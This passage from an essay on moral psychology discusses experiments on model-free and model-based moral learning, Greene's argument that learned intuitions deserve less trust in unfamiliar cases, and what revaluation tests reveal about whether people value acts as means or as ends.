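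More recent experiments test moral learning directly. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, adapted the two-step task so that choices could harm or spare another person, and their title gives the main finding. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, instead made the first choice a moral one. In each of 125 trials, 130 participants chose whether to send a runaway wagon towards a reservoir or towards a colleague on a closed track. The reservoir option followed the rules but risked spreading a disease to about 100 people, with a death rate of about 2%. The track option put one life at risk. A faulty computer sent the wagon the opposite way from the participant's choice 30% of the time.

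| What happened on the previous trial | Repeated the choice after a good outcome | Repeated the choice after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon went the chosen way | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Wagon went the opposite way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Model-free learning and planning have opposite effects after a computer error, as they do after a rare transition in the original two-step task. A mixture of the two would therefore have little effect there, as the second row shows. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that people use both methods to learn which moral strategy to follow. But the rule-following choice was always the left track, so people could have been learning about tracks instead of strategies. The effects were also small, and neither experiment tested an aversion held since childhood.

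### Greene's case for trusting some intuitions less

Joshua Greene accepts much of Cushman's account and draws a conclusion about ethics from it. The argument of Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned moral response earns trust by reflecting the outcomes of similar acts in the past, judged by values we accept.
2. Some problems differ from the conditions in which people learned the response.
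3. The response therefore deserves less trust on those problems.

Greene bases the opening premise on two requirements for good learning. The learner needs a representative set of cases and feedback that matches the values by which we finally judge the results. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, tasteless poison lacks the second, because it enjoys every meal and so learns that the food is good. Greene thinks many moral intuitions about other groups fail in the same way. Someone whose friends reward them for holding a prejudice learns to hold it more firmly, so more experience makes the problem worse.

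Ayars's doubts about personal history are less damaging to Greene because the premise does not require each person to learn the response in childhood. Greene also counts inherited responses as products of trial and error, because evolution selected them for their effects. A deontologist can make a deeper objection. If pushing the man is wrong because he has a right not to be used as a tool, an intuition that reflects this right would deserve trust even if it had never predicted an outcome. Greene could not reply that only outcomes matter without assuming the consequentialism he hopes to support. The learning account may explain how people came to have the intuition, but this alone can't show that the intuition is wrong.

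Greene summarises the philosopher Peter Railton's more favourable view of intuition. Railton argues that people's feelings come from flexible learning systems that combine many kinds of experience. He describes a defence lawyer who senses that her careful, detached style is losing the jury. She can't at first say why, but she changes her approach and wins. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, also discusses causal models and simulation. If an intuition draws on a rich model of a situation, it may reflect a change that a cached value would not.

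Greene agrees that some intuitions may be model-based. Rats find their way by mental maps, and people form grammatical sentences without working out the rules. But he argues that unconscious models can also be inflexible. If the grammar of English changed overnight, the new sentences would still sound wrong the next morning. He also distinguishes flexible learning from flexible use. A feeling may sum up years of varied experience, but someone who decides to push the man can't make the horror disappear. This answer lets Greene keep his conclusion, but the conclusion then depends less on the distinction between model-free and model-based valuation.

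Whether a present problem differs from those that shaped a response has to be checked case by case, and one changed feature doesn't make everything behind the response out of date. The footbridge case clearly differs, because pushing someone in front of a trolley almost never saves five lives. In another case, an adult brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and come to no harm. People condemn them even when they can't say what harm was done. Contraception removes the biological risk that probably helped to shape this reaction. But Railton replies that the pair were still risking their relationship, and Greene accepts that the intuition may rest on good evidence on this point.

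Judging that a case is different also requires a model, and the model may be wrong. A philosopher can stipulate that the man's body will stop the trolley, but nobody on a real bridge could be sure. Crockett suggests that rules against harm help keep people out of trouble when consequences are uncertain. The argument is therefore strongest for imaginary cases with guaranteed outcomes, and weaker for a real emergency in which someone has convinced themselves that harm will do good.

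If both premises hold, the response deserves less weight, but they don't show how much less, or that planning deserves more. A planner also relies on learned values for outcomes, and these can need relearning, as they did for rats that had never eaten pellets while full. Greene acknowledges that bad feedback can mislead a planner too. The case for consequentialism needs a further argument that people have better reasons for valuing the outcomes than for rejecting the act. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* also disputes the statistical support for an earlier version of Greene's argument, which relied partly on his own brain-imaging studies.

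### Means that become ends

A preference is *derived* if a person wants something because it leads, or once led, to something else they want. An *original* preference doesn't depend on another preference. A cached value is derived, since it only predicts reward, which is primary. But because a cached value doesn't record the outcomes it came from, the person may experience the act as simply bad. In *From moral concern to moral constraint*, Cushman asks why morality often feels like an absolute limit on what we may do, when the brain seems to make moral decisions much as it makes any others.

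On one view, we no longer have reason to act on a derived preference when it stops serving its purpose. Greene illustrates this with a rat that notices itself pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. It still feels a strong urge to press, and it knows that such urges are usually worth following, but it decides that this one is misguided and stops. The view fits the rat well because pressing the lever seems to have only one purpose, but an aversion to violence may have several. Someone who learned the aversion to avoid punishment may now depend on it to keep their temper, so it would still be useful if the punishment stopped.

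The psychologist Gordon Allport took a different view in 1937, arguing that a motive can become independent of the needs that first produced it. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but still longs for the sea. On Allport's view, the longing began with the sailor's need for wages but no longer depends on it, so telling him that he has enough money gives him no reason to stop wanting to sail.

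Unlike such a motive, a cached value should fade if the person keeps acting and the predicted outcome never comes, and this can be tested. If hitting a leg starts at −8 and the step size is 0.5, three harmless blows should bring it to −4, −2 and then −1. Cushman and colleagues found no significant difference between earlier and later acts, but each volunteer performed five different acts, once each. Having people hit the same pipe fifty times would be more informative, though they might learn only that *this* leg is safe to hit. Outside the laboratory, the value has no chance to fade in someone who never hits anyone, so a lifelong aversion need not be autonomous.

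Another view is that people care about whatever they endorse on reflection. One volunteer might dismiss the recoil as a nuisance, like a fear of harmless spiders. Another might be glad of it and worry about becoming someone who could smash a baby doll without flinching. On this view, the recoil would express something that the second volunteer cares about and the first does not. But even the second may value it only as a means of preventing real violence.

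Reflection can also produce excuses. Greene imagines two other rats that keep pressing the lever. One says it has a duty to press, and the other says a rat of good character would press. Both endorse the habit on reflection, but Greene would say they haven't considered how the urge arose. He wants moral reflection to include what science can tell us about the sources of our intuitions. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't decide every case, since the banker can know exactly why he first went to sea and still endorse his longing for it.

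### What a revaluation test can settle

Volunteers carried out pretend attacks they knew to be harmless, as a planner would, but their blood vessels tightened as if the attacks could do harm. A researcher who measured only their choices would probably conclude that model-based valuation was in control. Neither measurement is enough to tell which response, if either, expressed what the volunteers cared about.

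If someone stops wanting something as soon as the outcome it leads to loses value, that is good evidence that they wanted it mainly as a means. If they still want it, there are several possible explanations. A person might keep a promise after learning that nobody will benefit or ever find out. The cause could be a cached value that the news did not change, a motive that has become independent of its original purpose, or a considered belief that promises bind us whatever the outcome. A deontological principle is supposed to survive a change in outcomes, so a person who lives by one will look habitual in a revaluation test.

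The experimenter may also have changed the wrong outcome. People full of snacks sometimes kept pressing because they wanted some for later. Similarly, a volunteer who recoils from striking the doll may want to avoid acting like a violent person, and removing the harm doesn't change that goal. An experimenter could ask volunteers about such goals and offer them training that would remove the recoil. Turning down the training after learning where the recoil came from would be better evidence that a volunteer cared about it than repeated refusals to strike. But someone who thinks a means stops mattering once it no longer serves its end could still say that the volunteer was mistaken to keep the recoil.
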